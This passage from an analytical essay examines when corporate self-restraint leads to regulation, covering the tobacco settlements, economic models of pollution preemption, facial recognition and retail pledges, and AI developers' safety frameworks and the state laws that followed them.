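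Bulow and Klemperer's analysis helps explain why. They calculated that the June 1997 deal would have cost the companies only about $1 billion a year in profit while bringing governments about $13 billion. Smokers would have paid the rest through higher prices.

A rough calculation gives the same result. In 1997 a pack sold for about $1.90, of which the manufacturer kept 33 cents as profit. Adding 62 cents to cover the payments would raise the price by about a third. By most estimates, a 10% price rise cuts cigarette sales by about 4%, so sales would fall by 13%, to 20.8 billion packs. At 62 cents each, those packs would bring the governments $12.9 billion. The companies would lose 13% of their $7.9 billion profit, or about $1 billion.

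Bulow and Klemperer also thought the marketing limits would cost shareholders little. Companies spend so much competing for new smokers that they make very little profit on each, so they lose little if they all compete less. They judged the November 1998 settlement "equally bad", and Bulow was still arguing years later that it had preserved the companies' profits, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). They objected to who paid and who collected. They accept that higher prices reduce smoking, and a 13% fall in sales would be a large gain for public health, whoever profits from it.

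### Did Liggett bring about the settlement?

LeBow first settled almost two years after Mississippi sued, so he cannot have started the states' campaign. But he settled before the other companies began negotiating, and they changed position soon afterward. Philip Morris said in March 1997 that Liggett's second settlement "changes nothing", then agreed to a national deal three months later.

But court dates explain that timing equally well. Mississippi's attorney general was preparing for a trial in June 1997, and Florida's trial was due in August. The leaked Brown & Williamson papers had already helped a Florida smoker win $750,000 in August 1996, in the first personal injury case where a court admitted them. Lawsuits pending against Philip Morris rose from 86 at the end of 1994 to about 540 at the end of 1997, according to *Lawsuits Facing the Cigarette Industry* (1998), a report by Congress's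 auditors, the GAO. Liggett's example may have encouraged some of these suits, but the increase began before Liggett settled.

The terms of the Master Settlement Agreement offer little evidence of Liggett's influence. The agreement's limits on billboards and branded clothing resemble those Liggett accepted in 1996, but Liggett had taken them from the FDA's proposed rule of August 1995, which the negotiators could also read. Liggett's addiction warning did not become a general requirement. The closest match is disclosure, since the big companies eventually had to publish their documents too, but by then Minnesota's lawsuit had forced them to hand over millions of pages.

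Officials on the states' side gave Liggett much credit. Washington State Attorney General Christine Gregoire (1997) expected little money from Liggett itself but predicted that its help would "unleash billions of dollars" from the other companies. A lawyer for Hawaii called its admission "a critical turning point" (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, *Admission by Liggett 'a critical turning point'*, 1997). They were announcing a deal they had just made and had reason to make it sound important. Several legal and industry experts told The New York Times that they expected no major effect on the lawsuits, partly because so many damaging documents were already public.

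Those experts may have underrated what a defector adds to leaked documents. Someone has to explain old memos and confirm their apparent meaning, and Liggett had promised to help the states find witnesses and interpret documents. Michigan's attorney general, Frank Kelley, compared the company to a minor criminal who testifies against "the really bad guys". No one knows how much its evidence would have swayed a jury, because the companies settled before any state's case reached a jury verdict.

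The companies would probably have settled without Liggett, since they faced dozens of state lawsuits and the leaked papers were already in use. Liggett more likely affected when they settled. Its first deal showed that at least one defendant would pay to settle the states' claims. It also ended the unanimity on which the industry's defence depended, before LeBow had handed over any confidential papers.

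### A rule that Congress did not pass

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement applied nationwide marketing limits to almost the whole industry without a vote in Congress. Congress had spent a year on the 1997 deal and passed nothing, while the 1998 agreement took effect soon after the companies signed it. The negotiators avoided the need for a vote by leaving out protection from future lawsuits, which only Congress could grant. Courts in each state enforce the terms through consent decrees, which are court orders that both sides have agreed to.

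The companies' consent also made the limits harder to overturn. They had challenged the FDA's marketing rule in court, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco. Similar limits in the settlement survived because the companies had agreed to them by contract.

But a settlement binds only the companies that sign it, so the states still needed laws to cover the rest. State legislatures, which stood to lose billions of dollars if they refused, passed the escrow laws. Settling through lawsuits also depends on harm that has already happened and on a plaintiff with the standing and money to sue. The states had decades of medical bills to present, so they could threaten the cigarette companies with ruin.

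Bulow and Klemperer object that the settlements worked like a national cigarette tax for the benefit of the people who had sued. Smokers paid most of it but had no part in the negotiations.

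## When self-restraint keeps rules away

The big American cigarette makers held off lawsuits and laws for forty years by refusing to concede anything. An industry can sometimes also avoid regulation through small concessions. If companies clean up enough for the public to lose interest, they escape a stricter rule and keep choosing their own methods. Most economic research on this kind of preemption concerns pollution.

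### Giving just enough

People who want a law have to learn about the harm, find each other, raise money and lobby, while the companies lobby against them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare this to the cost of entering a market. (This is the economist John Maxwell, not the co-author of the DuPont study.) Polluters can sometimes keep citizens out of politics in the same way that established firms keep newcomers out of their market.

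The firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether organising is worth it. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a requirement. The firms foresee this, so they look for the smallest cleanup that will keep citizens from organising.

Suppose some factories release 100 tonnes of a chemical into a river each year. Every tonne they remove is worth $1 million to the residents downstream. Removing *x* tonnes costs the factories $(*x*²/100) million, so each tonne costs more than the last. If the residents organise, they will get a law that requires a cut of 60 tonnes, but organising costs them $20 million.

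If the factories do nothing, the residents organise and come out $40 million ahead, and the factories pay $36 million. If the factories voluntarily remove 40 tonnes, a law would remove only 20 more, and the benefit to residents would equal the cost of organising. The residents therefore don't organise and still get $40 million of benefit, while the factories pay $16 million. If organising cost $50 million, a voluntary cut of 10 tonnes would be enough to prevent a law, and if it cost more than $60 million, the factories could safely do nothing.

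Established firms normally deter a newcomer by making entry unprofitable, for example by threatening a price war. Maxwell and colleagues point out that polluters' voluntary cleanup instead leaves citizens better off even if they organise. Suppose every five tonnes the factories remove by choice would let a later law go one tonne further. After a voluntary cut of 40 tonnes, the law would require 68, and residents would find the extra 28 worth fighting for. The factories now have to remove 50 tonnes to avoid a law requiring 70. That costs them $25 million, still less than $36 million, and residents end up $10 million better off than if they had organised against factories that did nothing.

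In this example everybody gains. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, drew a similar conclusion about real industries in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, a 2003 article in the magazine *Regulation*. He thinks preemption is unlikely to harm the public, because activists who find the voluntary effort inadequate can still use the money and energy they saved to press for a law.

That reassurance depends on activists being able to come back as easily as before. If newspapers move on to another scandal and organising becomes harder, the factories can quietly do less, whereas a law would stay in force until somebody repealed it. Delay is another problem. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models firms, activists and a regulator interacting over time, and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but postpones action. Activists gain from self-regulation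 when no regulator is active, because firms then restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts. If a regulator is active, firms do it to forestall public rules, which benefits them and leaves activists worse off.

### Toxic releases in American states

If Maxwell and colleagues are right, companies should clean up more where citizens can organise more easily. This can be checked with the reports of toxic chemical releases that Congress required from American factories after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984.

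Maxwell and colleagues compared these releases across states, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more in states where more people belonged to such groups.

The result fits the theory, but it could also arise because people in states with many conservationists buy greener products, or because those states enforce existing laws more strictly. Cost savings are a less convincing explanation. Lyon describes how the Natural Resources Defense Council helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan, by 37% while saving $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and none accepted. The comparison of states suggests that a threat of regulation makes companies clean up, but it doesn't show whether their cleanup kept any law away.

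### Agreements made under a threat

Sometimes officials propose the restraint themselves, telling a company that they will seek a law unless it agrees to cut its pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that when officials bargain with a single firm, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature.

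Suppose a law would make a firm remove 100 tonnes of pollution at a cost of $5 per tonne, and the firm could do the work for $4 per tonne if it chose its own method. Each tonne removed is worth $10 to society. Let *p* be the probability that the law passes if the firm and officials do not reach an agreement. Without an agreement, the firm expects to pay $500*p*, so it will agree to remove up to 125*p* tonnes. Society gains $5 per tonne under the law and $6 under the agreement, so officials will accept anything above about 83*p* tonnes.

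| Chance of a law | Least that officials accept | Most that the firm accepts | Expected cut without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| 40% | 33 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| 80% | 67 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes |

The stronger the threat, the more the firm will give up. At 80% it would even agree to remove everything, which is the best outcome for society in this example, but officials might settle for two-thirds of that. In every row, the agreement could be better or worse for the river than waiting for the legislature, depending on who bargains harder. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) concluded that such agreements could be either.

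With many firms, each one would like the others to do the work, since they all benefit if no law is passed. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a collective target or face an emissions tax, and found that some firms would still have reason to take part.

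To see why, suppose ten identical firms will each pay a $110 million tax unless the industry removes 50 tonnes, which costs $10 million a tonne. If five firms do all the work, each pays $100 million, which is less than the tax. If one dropped out, the other four would have to pay $125 million each and would prefer the tax, so the firm that left would be taxed too. All five therefore stay in, and the other five pay nothing.

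The five firms that are paying have a grievance, because a law that divided the same cut evenly would cost each of them only $50 million. Restraint that began as a way to avoid a rule can therefore give firms a reason to ask for one. The eight companies in the EPA's PFOA programme were in a similar position until the 2020 rule on imports.

The threat of regulation is essential to all of this, and governments often lack one. Segerson's (2018) review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong regulatory threat. Lyon argues that American government programmes tend to appear when that threat is weak, after a mandatory measure has failed. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, gave up by June, and relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes in its climate plan later that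 year. Lyon adds that companies will spend more to defeat a law if they expect a generous voluntary programme to follow.

### Committing early to weaken a standard

A company can also weaken a rule that is certain to come. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms whose products differ in quality, for instance in how much they pollute. Customers who care about quality buy from one and bargain hunters buy from the other, so neither firm has to cut prices much. A minimum standard forces the dirtier firm to improve, and the cleaner firm then improves too, to stay ahead. The products still become more alike, so prices fall, and customers gain while the firms' profits shrink.

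But years can pass between a legislature's demand for a standard and the regulator's setting it. If the cleaner firm uses that time to commit itself to a certain quality, perhaps by building a factory it cannot easily alter, a strict standard will improve only its competitor's product. The regulator then has less to gain from strictness, so it chooses a weaker standard.

In a simplified example, each step of strictness is worth $5 million to society, $3 million from the dirtier product and $2 million from the cleaner one. The first step costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on, so the regulator goes up to the fifth step. If the cleaner firm can no longer respond, each step is worth only $3 million and the regulator stops at the third. Society ends up worse off, even though the firm may have been praised for acting before it had to.

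Denicolò names this model and that of Maxwell and colleagues as leading examples of the preemption approach. His own model gives the opposite result, mainly because officials in it learn the cost of compliance from the firm's restraint. In the model of Lutz and colleagues, the regulator has nothing to learn from the firm's commitment, so the commitment only reduces what a standard can achieve. Real officials rarely know an industry's costs, so Denicolò's assumption is more realistic for a new technology. But a regulator that has spent years on an industry may have little to learn from one firm's announcement.

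### What voters, activists and officials want

Maxwell and colleagues assume that people who see companies cleaning up become less eager for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can push for environmental rules. They reached the activists with the help of the conservation group Audubon and the officials in a pilot for a survey panel called CivicPulse. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

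Support for much stricter regulation fell in all three groups when companies were already running a fairly modest voluntary programme, and it fell most when every company in the industry had joined. The result for officials matters most, because it suggests that companies can influence the people who write rules without lobbying them. Malhotra thinks companies use some self-restraint to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that a law isn't worth the trouble (Stanford GSB, 2019). He doubts the usual view that companies do it to please customers, since there is evidence that customers care mostly about price.

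Survey answers are weak evidence of how a legislature will vote, and in a real dispute somebody usually attacks the voluntary programme. The boycott of StarKist continued after the company offered in 1989 to fund dolphin research, the kind of modest step that ought to reduce pressure.

Some evidence points the other way. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of whether companies' adoption of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs changes support for laws requiring them. People might think that companies had solved the problem, or they might decide that it needs a law. Dana and Nadler found that announcing these practices can increase support for such laws, although the effect depended on people's political views. They suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

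These findings may be compatible, because Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what companies were doing, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted. If a company uses a little less plastic, people have a reason to think a total ban is excessive. But if the proposed law would require cage-free eggs, a company that already sells only those makes it harder to argue that nobody can afford to comply. We don't know whether the findings would still differ if the same people were asked about the same laws, because neither study was designed to test this.

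### Restraint that averts a rule and restraint that invites one

The size of a firm's sacrifice matters mainly relative to the law people have in mind. If a firm takes only a small step, the harmful product stays on sale and the industry can call the law an overreaction. A firm that stops selling the product entirely cannot make that argument, and it shows that at least one producer can manage without it.

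Restraint deters a law only while the law remains hard to pass. The argument of Maxwell and colleagues implies that a complete stop by every company should be the best protection against a law, because a law would add nothing. 3M's withdrawal from PFOS suggests otherwise, since the EPA proposed a rule within five months. The withdrawal reduced the benefit of a rule, but it reduced the difficulty of passing one even more, because no domestic producer was left to object.

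Lyon mainly distinguishes industries that act together to avoid regulation from single firms that seek an advantage over competitors. His example of an industry acting together is Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental commitments that the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a condition of membership after the Bhopal disaster. A survey had shown that Americans trusted the industry about as much as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association's former president, Fred Webber, called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

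Responsible Care may not have prevented much regulation. Congress had passed the reporting law by 1986, and in 1990 it ordered the EPA to regulate 189 toxic air pollutants. Lyon doesn't compare the chemical industry with one that faced the same anger and did nothing.

The solvent example supports his distinction, however. Firm A gains from the rule there, so on its own it has reason to invite it. But firm B loses 297 more than A gains, so if B can compensate A, for instance through a trade association that looks after both, together they have reason to prevent the rule. Similar compensation may have kept the cigarette companies united for a while, since Philip Morris was paying part of Liggett's legal fees before Liggett settled.

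A rule may still follow when competitors join in, as one did after all three big tuna canners made the same pledge. Their restraint may have helped bring about that rule and prevent the harsher one first proposed.

A firm's lobbying is another clue to which outcome it wants. By 2003, Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5% below their 1990 level. That year Randy Overbey, the head of its energy division, explained why the company would testify for a mandatory climate law. He wanted the law to count past reductions when allocating emission permits, so Alcoa would benefit fully from its restraint only if the law passed.

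Governments can create this motive deliberately or by accident. The George W. Bush administration urged industries to make voluntary commitments, which would reduce demand for a climate law. It also promised that firms that cut emissions early would get credit under any future law. Those credits would be worthless without a law, so every firm that earned them had a new reason to want one.

A firm that asks for a law may also be trying to avoid a different one, as DuPont was when it backed a moderate treaty in 1987 and the drug makers were when they asked for federal packaging standards in 1982. The important comparison is between the rule the firm asks for and the one it expects if it stays silent.

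## Costly restraint that no general rule followed

Some companies have given up business and publicly called for a law without getting one. Few accounts of corporate responsibility dwell on them, because a sacrifice makes a better story when something came of it. Historians discuss DuPont's announcement, for example, because they are writing about the Montreal Protocol.

Looking only at cases where a rule followed creates selection bias. Suppose ten companies restrained themselves and an industry-wide rule followed each time. If 25 companies restrained themselves in total, 40% of them got a rule, but if 200 did, only 5% got one. If governments regulate 20% of similar harms when no company moves first, restraint seems to double the chance of a rule in the first case and cut it by three-quarters in the second. We can't tell which case is true from the ten successes alone.

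The bias also affects what the successes seem to have in common. Public alarm preceded most of the rules in the five main cases, but alarm is a poor explanation for those rules if it also preceded the failures.

### Three technology companies and the police

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. One target was facial recognition software, which police use mostly to compare a photo of an unknown person with a database of faces. Researchers had found that many of these programs made more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others.

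IBM moved first. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He also called for a national discussion of whether police should use the technology at all. (The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter.)

IBM's promise covered only "general purpose" facial recognition, which left the company some room. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that in 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract for a Home Office biometrics system in Britain, whose last stage was face matching for the police. IBM saw no conflict with its promise, because the system would compare suspects with stored photos and could not scan crowds on video. But in September 2020 IBM had described matching one face against many as the type of facial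 recognition most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling. According to TechSpot, Krishna's post had disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022.

Two days after IBM acted, Amazon announced in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it would bar police from using its facial recognition service for a year, with exceptions for groups that rescue trafficking victims. Amazon hoped the pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". In May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice, as Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The pause covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. After a Justice Department disclosure about the FBI and Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure did not show a breach of the pause,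 since Rekognition has many functions that do not compare faces.

On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed its use. He added that it was not supplying them with any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft has kept its word, and its licensing terms still forbid US police departments to use its facial recognition service. But it gave up only future sales, and a law it found acceptable would let it enter the market.

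Advocacy groups called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke (2020), *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). That was a fair suspicion about a one-year pause, but less fair by 2023, when Amazon was still observing it. A better criticism is that the pause cost Amazon little. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that the three companies were "not very significant players" in this market and that the specialist suppliers had far more to lose by leaving (CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020)).

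By Spence's logic, officials could infer from the three exits that sales to the police mattered little to these companies. The exits gave officials no evidence about whether the police could manage without the software, whereas DuPont's exit from CFCs had persuaded the head of the EPA that substitutes were within reach.

### The companies that kept selling

Smith acknowledged that the pledges would work less well if other companies did not join (Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*). NEC and Ayonix of Japan, Cognitec of Germany, iOmniscient of Australia and the American company Clearview AI said they would keep selling to police. Clearview had 2,400 active police accounts, some of them free trials (Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*).

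When 3M left PFOS, Chinese producers had to expand to fill even part of the gap. In this case, the specialist suppliers already had most of the business, so there was hardly a gap to fill.

In early 2020 Clearview had about 3 billion images collected from the internet. By February 2026 it had more than 60 billion, and US Customs and Border Protection had signed a $225,000 contract for access, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) spent nearly $4 million on Clearview's technology, partly to identify people it believed had assaulted officers (404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition*). The 2020 pledges concerned police departments, so Clearview would probably have won this business without them.

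### Cities and states

Many local governments restricted facial recognition, but they started before the companies did. San Francisco had banned its use by the city, and by 2019 five states had banned its use with police body cameras. Boston passed a ban later in June 2020. About two dozen state and local governments passed limits from 2019 through 2021, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2022), which attributes them to studies of racial disparities and the Black Lives Matter protests. The companies' pledges may have contributed to the later limits, though the report does not mention them as a cause.

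Some of these limits did not last. Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, through a process that gave developers little say. The next year their lobbyists were ready, and the state replaced the ban with rules. Police could use software that scored at least 98% accuracy in a federal test, but could not scan people in real time or treat a match as probable cause. Lashrecse Aird, who led the campaign for the ban, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere.

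New Orleans reversed its ban in July 2022, when the city led the nation in murders, according to *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade group that represents the vendors. The city's new ordinance limited searches to specific cases of violent crime, but police later violated it by using a private organisation's live camera system (EPIC's *Project Dystopia*).

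Even so, state rules kept spreading. Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) lists 15 states that limited police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024. Montana and Utah require a warrant, Maryland allows the technology only for certain serious crimes, and seven states forbid police to arrest someone based on a match alone. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, however, expired in January 2023. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. The state totals probably differ because the two sources include different kinds of limits. New Jersey's, for example, comes from a court ruling.

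These laws regulate how police use the software but leave companies free to sell it, so IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had little influence on what the laws contain.

### Congress

In June 2020, at least a dozen bills in Congress touched on facial recognition. The Democrats' police reform bill would have limited federal officers' use of the technology and banned its use with body cameras (Michigan Public (2020)). IBM backed that bill, and Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice-president, later urged Congress to send it to the president, but it never became law.

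Members of Congress were still introducing bills six years later. The *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* would require police to log their searches and submit to audits and bias tests. A bill of February 2026 would ban ICE and CBP from using the technology and make them delete the data (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026)). In September Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a wider moratorium on federal use, which only another act of Congress could lift. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on facial recognition, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

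### Cigarettes at CVS

In February 2014 CVS, one of the two largest American pharmacy chains, announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. It expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, under 2% of its revenue, and ended tobacco sales that September. CVS asked for a law only mildly. Its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, and the physician Steven Schroeder wrote in the medical journal JAMA that regulation would be appropriate if other pharmacies did not stop voluntarily.

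After CVS stopped selling cigarettes, its main competitor, Walgreens, kept selling them, and no federal rule followed. Massachusetts banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2018 and New York did so in 2020, but San Francisco and Boston had passed such bans years before CVS stopped.

CVS's own researchers studied the effect on smokers in a 2017 paper in the American Journal of Public Health. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than other households. In 13 states where CVS had many stores, smokers bought about 95 million fewer packs over eight months, a drop of around 1%. The researchers had an interest in a good result, but the finding is plausible because smokers may sometimes not bother to make a separate trip for cigarettes.

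### Rifles at Dick's Sporting Goods

On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines, and refused to sell any gun to anyone under 21. Its chief executive, Edward Stack, asked lawmakers to ban those rifles and magazines, raise the minimum age to 21 and require background checks on all sales. He later estimated the lost sales at about $250 million, or roughly 3% of annual revenue.

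Walmart raised its own minimum age the same day. Nine days later, Florida raised the legal age to 21, but its governor had proposed this before Dick's announcement. In 2022, after a massacre at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a gun law that tightened background checks on buyers under 21 but didn't raise the age or ban any rifle. Washington and Illinois banned assault-style rifles in 2023, so Stack got part of what he wanted in some states.

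### Where the cases differ

| Case | Agency that could already act | Organised opposition | Firm's share of the market | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | EPA, for American production | European producers | 20–25% of world CFCs | Ozone hole |
| Tylenol | FDA | None; the industry asked for a rule | A leading brand | Seven murders |
| StarKist | FTC, for false labels only | Boat owners | 72–84% with the two that followed | Film of dying dolphins |
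| 3M | EPA | No other American producer of PFOS | All American PFOS | None sudden |
| Liggett | None; the states sued | The larger cigarette makers | About 2% | None sudden; leaked papers |
| Facial recognition | None for local police | Police and remaining vendors | Very small; Microsoft had none | Murder of George Floyd |
| CVS | None | Cigarette makers and other retailers | Small | None |
| Dick's | None for the rifle ban | Gun makers and owners' groups | Small | Parkland shooting |

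The clearest difference is in what officials could do without a new law. The FDA ordered sealed packaging in five weeks and the EPA proposed its PFOS rule in five months, both under existing powers. No federal agency had such power over the software that local police buy. The FDA has regulated tobacco since 2009, but the law that gave it this authority forbids it to ban sales by a particular kind of shop, such as pharmacies. Stack's main requests required legislation from Congress.

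Opposition mattered partly because it continued after news coverage faded. The remaining facial recognition vendors had strong reasons to fight a general rule, and police departments, which politicians trust more than vendors, wanted the product. The gun maker Mossberg stopped supplying Dick's in retaliation, and the gun industry's trade association expelled the retailer. By contrast, the big tuna canners and the drug makers had their own reasons to want a federal standard.

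A large market share helps a company's restraint lead to rules for its whole industry. 3M's exit left the United States without a PFOS producer, whereas smokers could still buy cigarettes nearby after CVS stopped selling them. Liggett is the exception, because it had a small market share but its confidential papers could hurt much larger companies.

The shock that led to a rule fastest, the Chicago poisonings, threatened the sellers' own business. Floyd's murder put police under pressure, but NEC and Clearview kept them as customers, and police could later cite the rise in homicides as a reason to buy more. The Parkland shooting was at least as shocking as the Chicago poisonings, but gun makers did not need a federal rule to keep selling guns.

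### What eight cases can show

Eight cases can disprove a claim that a condition is always necessary or always sufficient. Liggett shows that a restrained firm does not need a large market share for its industry to be regulated, and Parkland shows that a terrible event and a prominent retailer's sacrifice do not guarantee a federal law.

These cases cannot show how often restraint leads to a rule, because each was chosen for its outcome. The failures are also unusually famous. A small manufacturer may never appear in a newspaper if it quietly drops a harmful product and loses its customers to competitors.

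The eight cases also can't show which of the four differences matters most. Four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and in these cases the features tend to occur together. The facial recognition, CVS and Dick's cases all lacked an agency with the necessary power, faced opponents and involved firms with small market shares.

It may also be too early to judge some of these cases. In 1983, eight years after DuPont's conditional pledge, an observer could reasonably have considered it a failure. The facial recognition pledges were only six years old in 2026.

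Changes within one place are more informative because much else stays the same. Virginia's reversal after the vendors organised is the best example. But violent crime and the measured accuracy of the software were also changing in those years, so the reversal cannot be attributed to lobbying alone.

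## What AI developers have given up so far, and what became law

The record of self-restraint by AI developers is more recent than the facial recognition pledges. It begins in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By December 2026, three American states had made parts of such policies legally required, but Congress had passed nothing similar.

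### Promises to pause

The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For each level, Anthropic described tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model at that level would need. Anthropic pledged to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The condition was more precise than the one in DuPont's pledge, but Anthropic ran the tests itself.

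Competitors copied the format. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and promised not to keep developing a model whose risk it still rated "critical" after adding safeguards. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, told governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks recruitment drives much of this copying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in, which would lead competitors to overestimate its importance.

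The promise to pause did not last as well as the format. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its old promise to pause. It would now consider a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would help nobody. The original pledge had never led Anthropic to pause training in nearly two and a half years.

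### From frameworks to state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

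| Subject | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Sets levels and tests for each | The company must describe the thresholds it uses |
| Safeguards | Lists measures for each level | The company must describe how it applies safeguards |
| Theft of a model | Sets security standards by level | The company must describe its security practices |
| Safeguards not ready | Stop training stronger models | Nothing required |
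| Changing the policy | Anthropic's board approves changes | The company must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Breach | No legal penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law covers much the same subjects as the voluntary policies, but it lets each company set its own standards and has no equivalent of the commitment to pause. A developer that promised in its framework to pause would break the law by ignoring that promise, though it could avoid this by rewriting the framework first. A cautious lawyer would advise leaving the promise out. Anthropic now keeps two documents, its voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law.

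The match between SB 53 and the companies' frameworks is good evidence that company practice shaped the law. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, arguing that it would formalize what Anthropic and other leading developers were already doing. But California would probably have passed some law without the frameworks. In 2024 its legislature approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and appointed experts, who recommended more transparency. The frameworks gave legislators something workable to copy, and may also have made it easier to settle for a milder law.

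New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law requires published frameworks and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version New York's legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). In its 2024 policy, Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of its compliance.

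These laws added little burden for the companies that inspired them, which were already doing most of what the laws require. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare companies below the $500 million threshold, but Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that startups dispute that this protects them from the burden. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 policy essay that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" and had merely felt like all that was possible.

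### Holding back Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview had changed his assessment. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that this unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software.

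In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found from public evidence that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore probably real, even if the announcement also advertised the product.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about nine weeks, while selected organisations could use it. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave no figure for the lost revenue, and the selected organisations' use of the model was also good publicity. According to Axios, Anthropic's disclosure about the model "jolted" the Trump administration into acting as gatekeeper for the industry, but no statute followed.

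### Calls for a joint slowdown

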